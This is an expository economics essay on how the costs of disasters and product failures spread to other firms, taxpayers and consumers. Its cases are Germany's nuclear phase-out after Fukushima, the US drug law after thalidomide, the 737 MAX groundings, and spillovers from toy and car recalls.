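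In Germany, renewable energy companies gained nearly as much market value as nuclear utilities lost. *How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth* (Betzer, Doumet and Rinne, 2011) compared three big utilities (RWE, E.ON and EnBW) with 35 renewable energy companies over 20 trading days. The utilities had an abnormal return of −3.5 percent and lost about €2.1 billion in market value. The renewable companies gained 17.9 percent, or about €1.9 billion. The fourth reactor operator, Vattenfall, had no traded shares because the Swedish state owned all of it.

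Betzer and colleagues attribute these changes to Merkel's decision rather than the accident. The government announced it at 4:05 p.m. on March 14, before the German stock exchange closed. But the first explosion at the plant and the first reports of a possible meltdown had come over the weekend, so prices that day reflect both the accident and the announcement. American energy shares hardly reacted, which supports their interpretation because the United States had not changed its policy. But French shares fell 5.6 percent over the 20 days even though President Sarkozy had promised to keep the reactors, which is evidence against it.

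The Swiss result fits neither explanation neatly. Swiss energy companies lost 16 percent, far more than the German ones, though their government had closed no plants and only stopped plans for new ones. In Austria, which had no nuclear plants, energy companies gained 15.7 percent. Betzer and colleagues think investors expected the Austrian companies to sell electricity to Germany at higher prices. Italian shares barely moved.

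They also report that nuclear and conventional utilities in the rest of Europe gained €5.9 billion, and suggest that wealth moved to them from Germany. That is doubtful, because the average abnormal return behind the figure was only 0.7 percent and statistically insignificant. The euro figures also appear to be changes in market value that were not adjusted for overall stock market movements. For example, the German utilities' loss in euros halved between the first day and the twentieth, while their abnormal return stayed about the same.

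Investors had to sell their shares in renewable firms quickly to keep the full gains. Ferstl and colleagues found that eight German companies, most of them makers of solar equipment, lost an average of 16 percent over the following four weeks. One of them, Systaic, had an abnormal return of 96 percent on March 15 and was in insolvency proceedings by the start of April. Investors were betting on German politics as well as on the accident. The sector rose again on March 28, the day after the Greens' victory in Baden-Württemberg, when five of the six solar companies in the sample had abnormal returns of between 8.5 and 17.2 percent.

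### What German taxpayers paid

Reactor owners E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall wanted the state to cover their losses and challenged the 2011 phase-out law in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In December 2016 the court ruled that parliament could end nuclear power and could take back, without compensation, the extra operating years it had granted in 2010. The companies therefore could not recover most of what they had lost on paper in 2011.

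The court did grant them compensation for two smaller losses. Companies could recover money they had invested in their plants between the extension and the moratorium because they trusted the extension. RWE and Vattenfall also had a claim for electricity that the 2002 law had entitled them to produce but that they could no longer produce at their own plants before the new deadlines.

Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but in September 2020 the same court found that the law had never taken effect and would not have been adequate. In March 2021 the government settled with all four operators for about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. The three companies in Betzer and colleagues' study recovered about €1 billion, roughly half of the market value they had lost in the first weeks after the accident.

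Unlike the German companies, Vattenfall could sue as a foreign investor under the Energy Charter Treaty, an international agreement that protects energy investments. In 2012 it took Germany to arbitration in Washington for more than €4 billion, but it dropped the case as part of the settlement. German taxpayers paid Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, a large share of the settlement, mostly for unused production rights at Krümmel and Brunsbüttel. Those reactors had already been idle since 2009 and 2007, respectively, when the tsunami struck.

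### What replaced the reactors

The largest cost to the public came from the fuels that replaced the closed reactors. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimate it at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Even the low estimate for a single year exceeds the entire 2021 settlement. Most of the estimated cost is the value they place on lives shortened by air pollution.

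Their method relies on the order in which an electricity grid uses its power plants. The plants that are cheapest to run supply power first, and more expensive ones start up as demand rises. Wind, solar and nuclear plants cost little to run, so they come before coal and gas. When a reactor closes, plants later in the order have to produce more. Which ones do so depends on the hour, fuel prices, the weather and the capacity of the power lines.

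In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) explains how researchers estimated the effects of Germany's nuclear phase-out. They trained an algorithm on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict how much each German power plant would produce under given conditions. They then used it to predict hourly output with the closures and with the reactors still running, and took the difference as the effect of the phase-out. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost output, and still did in 2019. Wholesale electricity prices also rose. The researchers used the extra output to calculate the extra pollution, and the pollution to calculate the additional deaths.

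An older, higher estimate is still in circulation. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020), the draft of the same paper, put the cost at about $12 billion a year. According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, the draft attributed 1,100 deaths a year to the phase-out and valued the additional pollution at $8.7 billion, or about $8 million per death. The death figure comes from the same draft as the $12 billion estimate, so it should not be quoted beside the lower published range.

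According to the draft, higher wholesale prices raised the profits of most electricity companies at their customers' expense. E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall owned nearly three-quarters of Germany's conventional plant capacity, so the decision that closed their reactors also raised the earnings of their coal and gas plants. This may be one reason their shares did not fall further.

### Objections to the estimate

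The finding about coal differs from that of Skea and colleagues, who credited extra renewable power with replacing 60 percent of the output lost in 2011, because the two groups asked different questions. Skea and colleagues counted which sources grew that year. Jarvis and colleagues asked what would have happened if Germany had built the same wind and solar plants and kept its reactors, in which case the new plants would have displaced coal.

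The strongest point in dispute is whether Germany would have built its renewables if it had kept its reactors. Morris (2019) argues in *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* that it would not have. Germans had been saying for a decade that renewables were unlikely to grow if the reactors stayed open. From 2010 to 2018, German wind and solar output grew by 92 billion kilowatt-hours while nuclear output fell by 65 billion. In France, which kept its reactors, wind and solar output grew by only 27 billion. Emissions from Germany's power sector fell by more than 15 percent between 2010 and 2017.

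Germany's emissions fell, but they might have fallen further with the reactors running. The comparison with France is more relevant, but the two countries differed in much else. France had less to gain from wind and solar because its electricity already produced little carbon. Germany's subsidies for renewables dated from 2000, when all its reactors were due to run for years. Morris is probably right that some of the wind and solar plants depended on the phase-out. If so, the phase-out cost less than Jarvis and colleagues estimate, though nobody has shown by how much.

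Fukushima caused the whole cost only if the 2010 extension would otherwise have survived. Under the 2002 law, Germany would have burned much of the extra coal anyway, but somewhat later.

This problem is worse in the largest estimate. In *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report from two organizations that campaign for nuclear power, Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues (2026) attribute 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the closures up to March 2026. They assume that every reactor would have kept producing what it did in 2010, and that coal replaced 98 percent of the loss until 2023. But even the 2010 extension gave the oldest reactors only eight more years. They value the emissions at €74 billion by pricing every tonne at €78, the cost of a European carbon permit in September 2025, though permits were far cheaper for most of the 2010s.

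*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint that used hourly data, estimated 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes, about a quarter of the campaigners' figures. All of these estimates point in the same direction, and none is small compared with the money paid in the settlement.

The benefits of the phase-out are a lower risk of a nuclear accident and less radioactive waste. Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to conclude that the phase-out was worth it. Deschenes concedes that the benefits are hard to measure. Someone who gives extra weight to rare catastrophes, or who thinks that engineers underestimate them, could still defend the decision. Merkel made roughly that argument to parliament in 2011.

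### What Japan paid

Japan's bill was much larger, but most of it was for the damage. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation, cleanup and dismantling the plant at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. TEPCO could not have survived paying that. The state took a majority of its voting rights in 2012, and other nuclear operators now pay into the fund that finances compensation, much as investors had feared in April 2011. TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their money, and its customers, other companies and the state bore the remaining cost.

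*Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan* (2026) notes that the country's entire nuclear fleet shut down after the Fukushima accident. The backlash also hit utilities that had done nothing wrong, which lost the use of their reactors along with TEPCO and bought gas and coal instead. Jarvis and colleagues cite a study by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, who found that the switch raised electricity prices and led people to use less power, which increased deaths in very cold weather.

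The utilities again fared differently when reactors began to restart. Kyushu Electric was the first to restart a reactor under the new safety rules, in August 2015. Every reactor restarted before late 2024 was a pressurized water reactor. The first boiling water reactor, the type that had melted down, returned to service in the last months of 2024. TEPCO did not restart a reactor until January 2026, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, more than ten years after Kyushu Electric.

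Japan's experience shows a difference among firms not at fault that stock prices in 1979 did not. All the country's nuclear operators lost at first, those that shared the failed reactor design lost for longer, and the operator responsible for the disaster waited longest. Geography may explain part of this order, since many of the boiling water reactors were in the east and north, nearer to the disaster.

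### Changed minds and closed plants

German support for the phase-out outlasted the initial fear. A 2015 survey that Deschenes cites found 81 percent of residents in favor of it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed that by cutting off much of Germany's gas. The government let the last three reactors run a few months past their deadline of December 2022. When they closed on April 15, 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent of Germans thought the closure was wrong.

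By then the change of mind could save very little. Eight of the 17 reactors had been off the grid for 12 years, and operators were taking plants apart. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, who want the reactors reopened, wrote in 2026 that dismantling made restarts increasingly unlikely. Siemens, which had built most of the German reactors, had announced in September 2011 that it was leaving the nuclear business.

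A 2003 Belgian law required all seven of the country's reactors to shut by 2025. After the invasion of Ukraine, the government agreed with their owner to keep the two newest running until 2035. Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025, but three reactors still shut that year, two of them after the vote, leaving only the two with extensions.

Something similar happened in France on a smaller scale. Morris writes that François Hollande, campaigning for president in 2012 after the Fukushima accident, promised to cut the nuclear share of electricity from about 75 to 50 percent by 2025 without any research behind the figure. In 2017 the government postponed the target to 2035, and in 2023 parliament dropped it. But Fessenheim, the country's oldest plant, closed in 2020 and has not reopened.

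Switzerland can still reverse more of its phase-out, because its voters banned new plants without closing old ones. In August 2025 the Swiss government asked parliament to lift the ban. Even if voters agree, the country will have lost well over a decade. The Mühleberg plant shut down in 2019 without a replacement, although Bern's voters had endorsed one a month before Fukushima.

A nuclear phase-out can last long after the public mood behind it has changed, as in Italy. In October 2025, 14 years after voters last rejected new reactors, the cabinet approved a bill that would let the government write rules for them. If parliament and the public accept it, Italy will be starting again with no working reactors, almost 40 years after a vote prompted by the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union.

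The countries that had only paused could reverse course most easily because they still had engineers, suppliers and working plants. China resumed approvals after 19 months. South Korea had adopted a phase-out policy but, as Deschenes notes, put it on hold in 2022 over concerns about energy security, with most of its reactors still running.

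## Tighter rules at home after a drug or an aircraft fails abroad

Governments can replace reactors with other sources of electricity, but no country can do without medicines or airliners. After a drug or an aircraft fails abroad, regulators can tighten the rules for every maker or act only against the product that failed. The United States tightened its rules for all drug makers in 1962, after thalidomide, a West German sedative, had harmed thousands of children, most of them in Europe. In 2019 dozens of countries grounded one American aircraft model, the Boeing 737 MAX, after crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

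### Thalidomide and a stalled bill

Women who took thalidomide early in pregnancy had babies with severe deformities, such as hands growing directly from the shoulders. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the number harmed at more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept the drug out of American pharmacies because she found the company's testing inadequate.

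Some Americans took thalidomide even though it was unapproved, because the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients. The doctors did not have to tell anyone that the drug was experimental. According to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the agency identified 17 American cases of thalidomide birth defects. Some of the mothers had obtained the drug overseas, and Seidman counts only ten cases from tablets supplied within the country.

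Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, complaining that companies sold new drugs of doubtful value at high prices. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, reports that his original bill lacked support in the Senate. Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962 to revive the bill, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. That October, Congress passed a heavily revised version, the Drug Amendments of 1962, which dropped most of the provisions meant to lower prices and dealt mainly with safety and effectiveness.

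Thalidomide was thus a focusing event that a senator who already had a bill could use. The law only partly matched the disaster. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA had been responsible for drug safety for more than two decades, and that the main changes of 1962 concerned effectiveness, while the problem with thalidomide was safety. But the law also gave the FDA control over human trials, and American patients had received the tablets through such trials.

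### What every drug maker had to do

Under the 1938 law, a company gave the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days, or 180 at most, the company could start selling it. The 1962 law removed the time limit, so no company could sell a new drug until the FDA had approved it. Companies also had to prove that the drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Before testing a drug on people, they had to submit animal test results and a plan for the human tests, and they needed the patients' consent. Their advertisements could claim only the effects they had proved to the FDA and had to list side effects.

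Seidman illustrates the burden with paperwork from Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, and 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962. Its 1968 application for an anesthetic ran to about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes. Some of these drugs needed more testing than others. The rules applied equally to companies that had never handled thalidomide.

### Peltzman's estimate

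The best-known attempt to measure the cost of the tighter rules is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). It reports that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug with a single active ingredient that nobody has sold before.

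To find out how much of the fall the law caused, Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. He assumed that companies want a certain stock of drug formulas on the market, which depends on the number of prescriptions sold and on how much people spend on doctors. Each year they close part of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have:

new drugs(t) = k × (wanted stock(t) − existing stock(t − 1))

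Peltzman fitted the equation to the years 1948 to 1962 and found that k was about 0.67, so if companies wanted 60 more formulas than they had, they would introduce about 40 that year. The equation explained 80 percent of the variation over that period. He then put in the figures for prescriptions and doctors after 1962, and the equation predicted 41 new drugs a year. Companies had introduced about 16, and he attributed the whole difference of 25 a year to the law.

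Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if the drugs were useless. To test whether they were, Peltzman used expert committees' lists of the drugs that states would pay for under public assistance. The Illinois list included 31 percent of the drugs introduced from 1946 to 1962 and 27 percent of those introduced from 1964 to 1970. In California the share fell from 43 to 29 percent. If the FDA had been screening out mainly bad drugs, these shares should have risen.

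Peltzman estimated that patients lost benefits worth $300 million to $400 million a year, plus about $50 million because older drugs faced less competition and cost more. He subtracted the money that buyers no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work, about $56 million by his more realistic estimate. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year. The calculation leaves out safety, which he treated separately and more tentatively.

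### The decline before 1962 and outside the United States

At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before the law. Figures in *Innovation and Foreign Investment Behavior of the U.S. Pharmaceutical Industry* (Cohen, Katz and Beck, 1975) support this. Companies introduced 63 new single chemicals in 1959, 45 in 1960, 39 in 1961 and 27 in 1962, and Kennedy did not sign the law until October 1962. The cost of developing each one had been rising by 20 percent a year since 1951.

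Peltzman knew about the earlier fall, and his equation accounts for nearly all of it. The weakness, as Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas argue in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, is that he attributed to the law everything the equation could not explain after 1962. Some scientists thought the industry had used up the discoveries behind the drugs of the 1950s, and Peltzman's equation would not capture that.

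New drugs also became rarer during the 1960s in Britain, France, West Germany and Italy, where the American law did not apply. This is weaker evidence against Peltzman than it seems, because American companies had discovered many of the drugs sold in Britain. A fall in American research would therefore reduce the number of new drugs there too. Britain had also introduced its own rules in response to thalidomide.

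Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared how productive research was in the two countries. They divided the number of new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced at home by its research spending about five years earlier. In the table, productivity in 1966–70 is set at 100 for each country.

| Years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
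| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

By the late 1960s productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the 1962 law. Even so, they found that the law had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which is more than a third of the total increase. This is probably an underestimate, since British rules had tightened a little and British companies also had to satisfy the FDA when they sold in the United States. Britain's steeper fall after 1970 also points to regulation, because Britain began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1971. But the British figures include only two years before the American law, a short baseline for the comparison.

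Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but wrong to blame it for the whole decline. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that after thalidomide, doctors were bound to be warier of new drugs and companies less willing to risk their reputations on them, even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing." His objection matters a great deal for judging the law, but much less for deciding who bore the backlash from thalidomide. Drugs that companies abandoned out of caution are as much a spillover from the disaster as drugs they abandoned because of the paperwork. Only the part of the decline that came from scientists having fewer new drugs left to find was unrelated to it.

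### Who paid for the American law

Drug makers with no part in the disaster had to meet the new requirements, but Peltzman concluded that the law had not hurt producers as a group. Companies with established products faced fewer new competitors. The law instead hurt patients, through higher prices and drugs that never reached the market.

Smaller companies probably did worse. Cohen and colleagues report that the number of companies introducing new pharmaceutical products fell from 89 in 1963 to 33 in 1972. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms. Kefauver had begun his hearings because he thought the industry had too little competition.

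The FDA stayed cautious because Congress punished it for approving bad drugs but not for failing to approve good ones. Commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that his staff had lost count of the hearings criticizing the approval of a drug, but could not find any in the agency's history about a failure to approve one. Between 1968 and 1972 the FDA approved no new drugs for heart disease and circulation. Officials told senators in 1973 that Americans were missing nothing of value. The pharmacologist William Wardell then compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States in detail, and in 1974 the director of the FDA's drug bureau retracted the claim.

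### The grounding of the 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, but no country grounded the aircraft. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. A malfunction of MCAS, new software that automatically adjusted the aircraft's flight, caused both crashes, but investigators had not yet established this when governments began to act.

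China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX on March 11. Britain, Australia and the European Union's regulator followed on March 12, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) repeated that it saw no safety problem. Fortune (2019) noted that governments had for decades let the FAA decide which aircraft were fit to fly, and that American allies were now ignoring it. New Zealand, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates joined on March 13.

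Canada grounded the 737 MAX later that day. Its transport minister, Marc Garneau, cited a "similar profile" in the vertical movements of the two flights, according to DW's *Boeing grounds entire 737 MAX fleet* (2019). By then the MAX was still flying only in the United States, according to Aviation Today (2019). President Trump announced an American grounding within hours. In a statement quoted by Wings (2019), the FAA attributed its decision to evidence from the crash site and newly refined satellite data.

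Closeness to the American regulator explains which countries grounded the 737 MAX last better than the number of victims or the timing of the evidence does. Canada lost 18 citizens in the Ethiopian crash, more than any country except Kenya, but was among the last to act. The headline of Wingrove (2019), *Canada Grounds Boeing 737 Max as FAA Loses One of Last Allies*, described Canada as one of the regulator's few remaining allies. China, which was in a trade war with the United States, grounded the aircraft before the satellite data were ready. It kept the MAX out of service until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA lifted its own ban in November 2020, but a cautious regulator might have done the same without a trade war.

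### What Boeing, the airlines and Airbus lost or gained

One estimate puts Boeing's direct costs from the MAX grounding at $20 billion and its indirect costs at $60 billion. Deliveries of the MAX fell from 256 in 2018 to 57 in 2019 and 27 in 2020. Customers cancelled 183 orders in 2019. Boeing replaced its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and in January 2020 it stopped production. The coronavirus pandemic then cut air travel sharply, so the grounding can't account for all of the 2020 losses. Orders later recovered, and Boeing's net orders of 883 in 2023 were more than in any year since 2014.

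Airlines that had bought the MAX lost money through no fault of their own. Southwest, the largest American operator, estimated that the grounding reduced its operating income by $828 million in 2019. Boeing, the company at fault, compensated airlines for part of their losses, but its suppliers had less protection. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages, announced 2,800 layoffs in January 2020.

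Airbus, Boeing's only large rival, gained less than Boeing lost. It delivered 863 aircraft in 2019, 63 more than in 2018, while MAX deliveries fell by 199. Boeing delivered 380 aircraft in total, after almost matching Airbus the year before. Airbus had already sold several years' output of its competing A320 family, so an airline that cancelled a MAX would have faced a long wait for an A320. A few switched anyway, including the Saudi budget carrier flyadeal, but most waited for Boeing.

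### How far other regulators stopped trusting the FAA

The European Union's regulator had certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 alongside the FAA, relying heavily on American work. In September 2019 its director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agency would examine the redesigned aircraft itself and make its own test flights. The agency cleared the MAX in January 2021, two months after the FAA did.

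Investigators found that Boeing and the FAA favored cheaper solutions over a sounder design for the 737 MAX. They also questioned the program that let manufacturers' employees do part of the FAA's work. In December 2020, Congress tightened the program for every American aircraft maker, including those that had no part in the MAX.

The distrust centered on one aircraft and did not end the agreements under which regulators accept one another's certificates. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded all MAX 9s with that type of panel the next day, and the European regulator adopted the American order. The grounding lasted 20 days.

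### Why one disaster changed the rules and the other grounded a plane

With only two cases, decades apart and in different industries, nobody can say for certain which difference mattered most. The simplest difference is what regulators could ban. Thalidomide had never been on sale in the United States, so regulators could not remove it from pharmacies, and any new American law would apply to other drugs. The MAX was a single type of aircraft, recognizable by name, and aviation authorities could ground it under their existing powers.

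A comparison with Britain suggests that Kefauver's unfinished bill also mattered. Thalidomide was on sale in Britain and harmed far more children there than in the United States, which had 17 cases. Yet Britain's response was milder at first. From 1963 a committee reviewed the safety of new drugs before they went on sale, but companies did not have to prove that the drugs worked until 1971. The United States required that proof at once. Since the number of victims can't explain the stricter American response, the likelier explanation is the three years of hearings on worthless drugs.

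Regulators' reliance on one another probably also affected where the blame fell. European and Chinese authorities had accepted an aircraft that the FAA had judged safe, so after the crashes they had reason to doubt the FAA and could respond simply by withdrawing their acceptance. The FDA had never relied on a German approval, and had historically refused even to accept foreign trials as proof that a drug was safe and effective, so it had no such acceptance to withdraw after thalidomide. American critics instead looked for faults in their own system, and the remedy they chose applied to every company that sold drugs in the country.

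## Whether rival firms lose or gain when one firm's product fails

Airbus won few of Boeing's customers after the 737 MAX crashes because it had little to sell them. Buyers of cars and toys can switch more easily, so the own-fault view should hold for product recalls if it holds anywhere. In a recall, a firm takes back or repairs unsafe goods it has sold. Economists have studied recalls since the early 1980s and still disagree about whether they help or hurt rival firms.

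### Two effects in one figure

The change in a rival's sales is the number of customers it wins from the failed firm minus the number it loses because people now distrust the product in general. Suppose that makers A, B and C each sell 100,000 small cars a year, and A recalls its cars for faulty brakes. B and C each win 8,000 of A's customers. But B buys its brakes from A's supplier, and 9,000 of its own customers decide to wait or buy a bigger car. B's sales fall by 1,000, or 1 percent. A researcher who saw only that figure might conclude that the recall hardly affected B, although 17,000 people changed their plans.

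C uses another supplier and loses only 1,000 of its own customers, so its sales for the year rise by 7,000. Both makers won the same number of customers from A, so the gap of 8,000 between them is the extra spillover onto the maker that shares A's supplier. Researchers can rarely observe the two effects separately, and many use comparisons like this one.

The 9,000 customers that B lost are part of the damage from A's failure, even though B replaced nearly all of them. Net figures therefore understate the spillover and overstate A's share of the loss. Share prices also reflect investors' guesses about the cost of any new rules.

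### The toy recalls of 2007

In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. Most of the recalled toys contained too much lead, and nearly all of those came from China. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, used monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 through 2007 to study how parents responded. Stores had to remove recalled toys from sale, and 78 percent of those toys were no longer being sold anyway, so any fall in sales was in toys that had not been recalled.

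Manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25 percent fewer infant and preschool toys at Christmas 2007 than at Christmas 2005. Manufacturers with recalls lost about 30 percent more sales in the types of toy involved in the recalls than in their other types.

But the companies that had recalled toys did not lose the most overall. Mattel had 12 recalls, and its Christmas sales fell 18 percent from the previous year, after adjustment for sales earlier in each year, while the whole market fell 25 percent. Four of the ten largest manufacturers had recalls, and only one of them, RC2, lost more than the market. Tomy, which had no recalls, also did.

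Freedman and his co-authors suggest that the difference lay in what each company sold. RC2 and Tomy depended heavily on toy vehicles for preschoolers, while Mattel sold many kinds of toys. Parents who avoided one kind of Mattel toy could buy another, perhaps from Fisher-Price, without knowing that Mattel owned the brand. Mattel may therefore have kept some sales that would otherwise have gone to its rivals.

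Two of the largest recalls had opposite effects on rivals. RC2 recalled 1.5 million Thomas the Tank Engine wooden trains and accessories in June 2007 and another 200,000 in September. In August, Mattel recalled 967,000 toys, most of them *Sesame Street* and *Dora the Explorer* figures.

| Toys | Change in Christmas sales, 2006 to 2007 (percent, adjusted) |
|---|---|
| RC2's Thomas vehicles | −58.5 |
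| Other companies' Thomas vehicles | −42.9 |
| Other companies' toys that were neither Thomas products nor vehicles | −21 |
| Mattel's Dora figures and playsets | −53 |
| Mattel's other Dora toys | Slight rise |
| Other companies' Dora toys | More than +40 |

Thomas toys from different makers are much alike, so parents may have suspected all of them or forgotten which ones RC2 had recalled. The other Dora toys included umbrellas, a toy kitchen and electronic learning games, which are easy to tell apart from a painted figure. A parent whose child wanted a Dora present could choose one of those instead. The sales data at this level of detail were too sparse for statistical tests, but the contrast between the two cases is large.

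The 25 percent loss for companies without recalls is uncertain, partly because the estimate includes the effect of anything else that reduced sales across the toy industry that year. Sales of video games rose about 43 percent and book sales held steady, so a general fall in spending is an unlikely cause. In a Harris poll that October, 33 percent of American adults said they would buy fewer toys because of the recalls. The size of the fall also depends on the adjustment. Without it, Christmas sales across the market were down 13 percent from 2006.

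Some parents also bought fewer but more expensive toys, so the companies' revenue fell less than their unit sales. In the version published three years later, Freedman and colleagues (2012) still reported large losses for manufacturers that had recalled nothing. The spillover was therefore probably sizable, though it may have been well below a quarter of sales.

### Japanese cars and a shared country of origin

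In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars, many because the accelerator could stick. Borah and Tellis (2016), in *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, studied what people wrote online about 48 car models from Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler during a series of recalls in that period. Software sorted 18 months of comments from more than 1,000 websites into favorable and unfavorable.

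They then fitted a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each car model's daily figure from the previous days' figures for all the models. If complaints about the Toyota Corolla regularly come before complaints about the Honda Civic, the regression detects the pattern. It can't show whether the Corolla complaints caused the Civic ones, because a news report about sticking accelerators could prompt both.

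Complaints about one car model spread to other models of the same brand and to other brands' models of the same size. They spread most between brands from the same country, and more from a leading model to a lesser one than the reverse. According to the University of Washington, where Borah taught, a recall of the top-selling Corolla did more harm to the Nissan Sentra than a Sentra recall did to the Corolla. Ames, in *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press*, quotes the researchers' estimate that other brands shared in 67 to 74 percent of the effect of negative talk.

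Chrysler gained after a Toyota recall. Complaints about its cars fell, and its sales rose for a time. But Chrysler was the only non-Japanese brand of the four, so the contrast between countries depends on one company, which had gone through bankruptcy in 2009.

The spillover was also small financially. Online talk about a competitor's recall cost an innocent company an average of $7.3 million in market value over six days. That was at most a few hundredths of a percent of the value of Honda or Nissan, which were each worth tens of billions of dollars.

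A larger study found that sharing a country of origin had the opposite effect. Giannetti and Srinivasan (2021), in *The cloud and its silver lining*, followed monthly US sales of 124 car models from 21 brands between 2006 and 2015, when there were 559 recalls. They left out any model that had itself been recalled in the previous year, to isolate the effect of other models' recalls. A model's sales fell when its own brand recalled other models, but rose when other companies from the same country issued recalls.

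Their explanation is that people who give up on one car look for a similar one. In 2010, sales of the Toyota Camry fell 20 percent, and the Honda Accord outsold it. A driver who likes how Japanese cars handle and trusts their makers in general can replace a Camry with an Accord more easily than with a Chrysler.

Giannetti and Srinivasan also found that the gain from a fellow Japanese or American company's recall was smaller for expensive and heavily advertised cars. Their coefficients imply that, for a $25,000 car with $20 million of advertising a year, twice as many recalls by other companies from the same country would go with sales about 8 percent higher. This figure is very rough because the published coefficients are rounded.

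The two studies may have measured different stages of the same process. Borah and Tellis tracked daily reactions, when nobody yet knew how far a fault extended. Giannetti and Srinivasan counted recalls over the previous 12 months, by which time buyers had seen that Honda's accelerators worked. Also, most recalls in a ten-year sample are routine, and buyers learn nothing from them about other companies. Toyota's recalls were a national scandal about a fault that drivers could imagine in any car.

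Share prices give some support to the idea that carmakers from the same country share a reputation. Greenland, in *Essays in applied microeconomics*, analyzed stock market reactions to all published American car recalls from 1966 to 2011 and found evidence that consumers judge quality by a car's country of origin as well as by the company's own record.

Toyota's competitors tried to win its customers, with mixed results. Zhou, Sridhar and colleagues, in *Promotions as competitive reactions to recalls and their consequences*, found that the recalls led competitors to offer promotions worth about $850 a car on average, but that these had no significant average effect on sales. Half of the premium brands increased their promotions, and 86 percent of the premium brands benefited from doing so. Among ordinary brands, 36 percent increased them, and for most the promotions had no effect or a negative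 one.

This is only limited evidence that rivals don't gain, because Zhou and colleagues tested whether discounts won extra customers, and a competitor could have gained customers without offering any. Some companies also preferred to hold back. A Honda executive told dealers that the company would not react "in a predatory way," and Honda cut its advertising for the Accord in the months after Toyota's recalls.

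### Two Volkswagen failures

Two Volkswagen failures, within a year of each other and in different countries, affected competitors in opposite ways. On October 17, 2014, Volkswagen recalled the New Sagitar, a sedan sold in China. In *How Do Brands Change Their Advertising Spending in Response to a Rival's Product Recall?*, Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2025) followed 62 competing models in 308 Chinese regions for 16 weeks before the recall and 15 weeks after it.

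Fang and colleagues used regression discontinuity in time, fitting a trend to the weeks on each side of the Sagitar recall and attributing any sudden jump at that date to the recall. After the recall, competitors cut their total advertising by 50 percent. They spent 25 percent more on advertisements about price and 71 percent less on advertisements about quality. Fang and colleagues think managers feared that advertising quality would lead buyers to compare their cars with the Sagitar. Competitors' sales nevertheless rose by 35.3 percent on average, and rose more where they had advertised less.

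A rise of that size across 62 models is too large for one recall to explain. If the average competitor had sold only a tenth as many cars as the Sagitar, the extra sales would have been more than twice the Sagitar's entire sales. The weeks after the recall ran from late October to the start of February and included the end of the year, when car sales in China are usually high. Results for a second recall in China were consistent, so competitors probably did gain, but by much less than a third.

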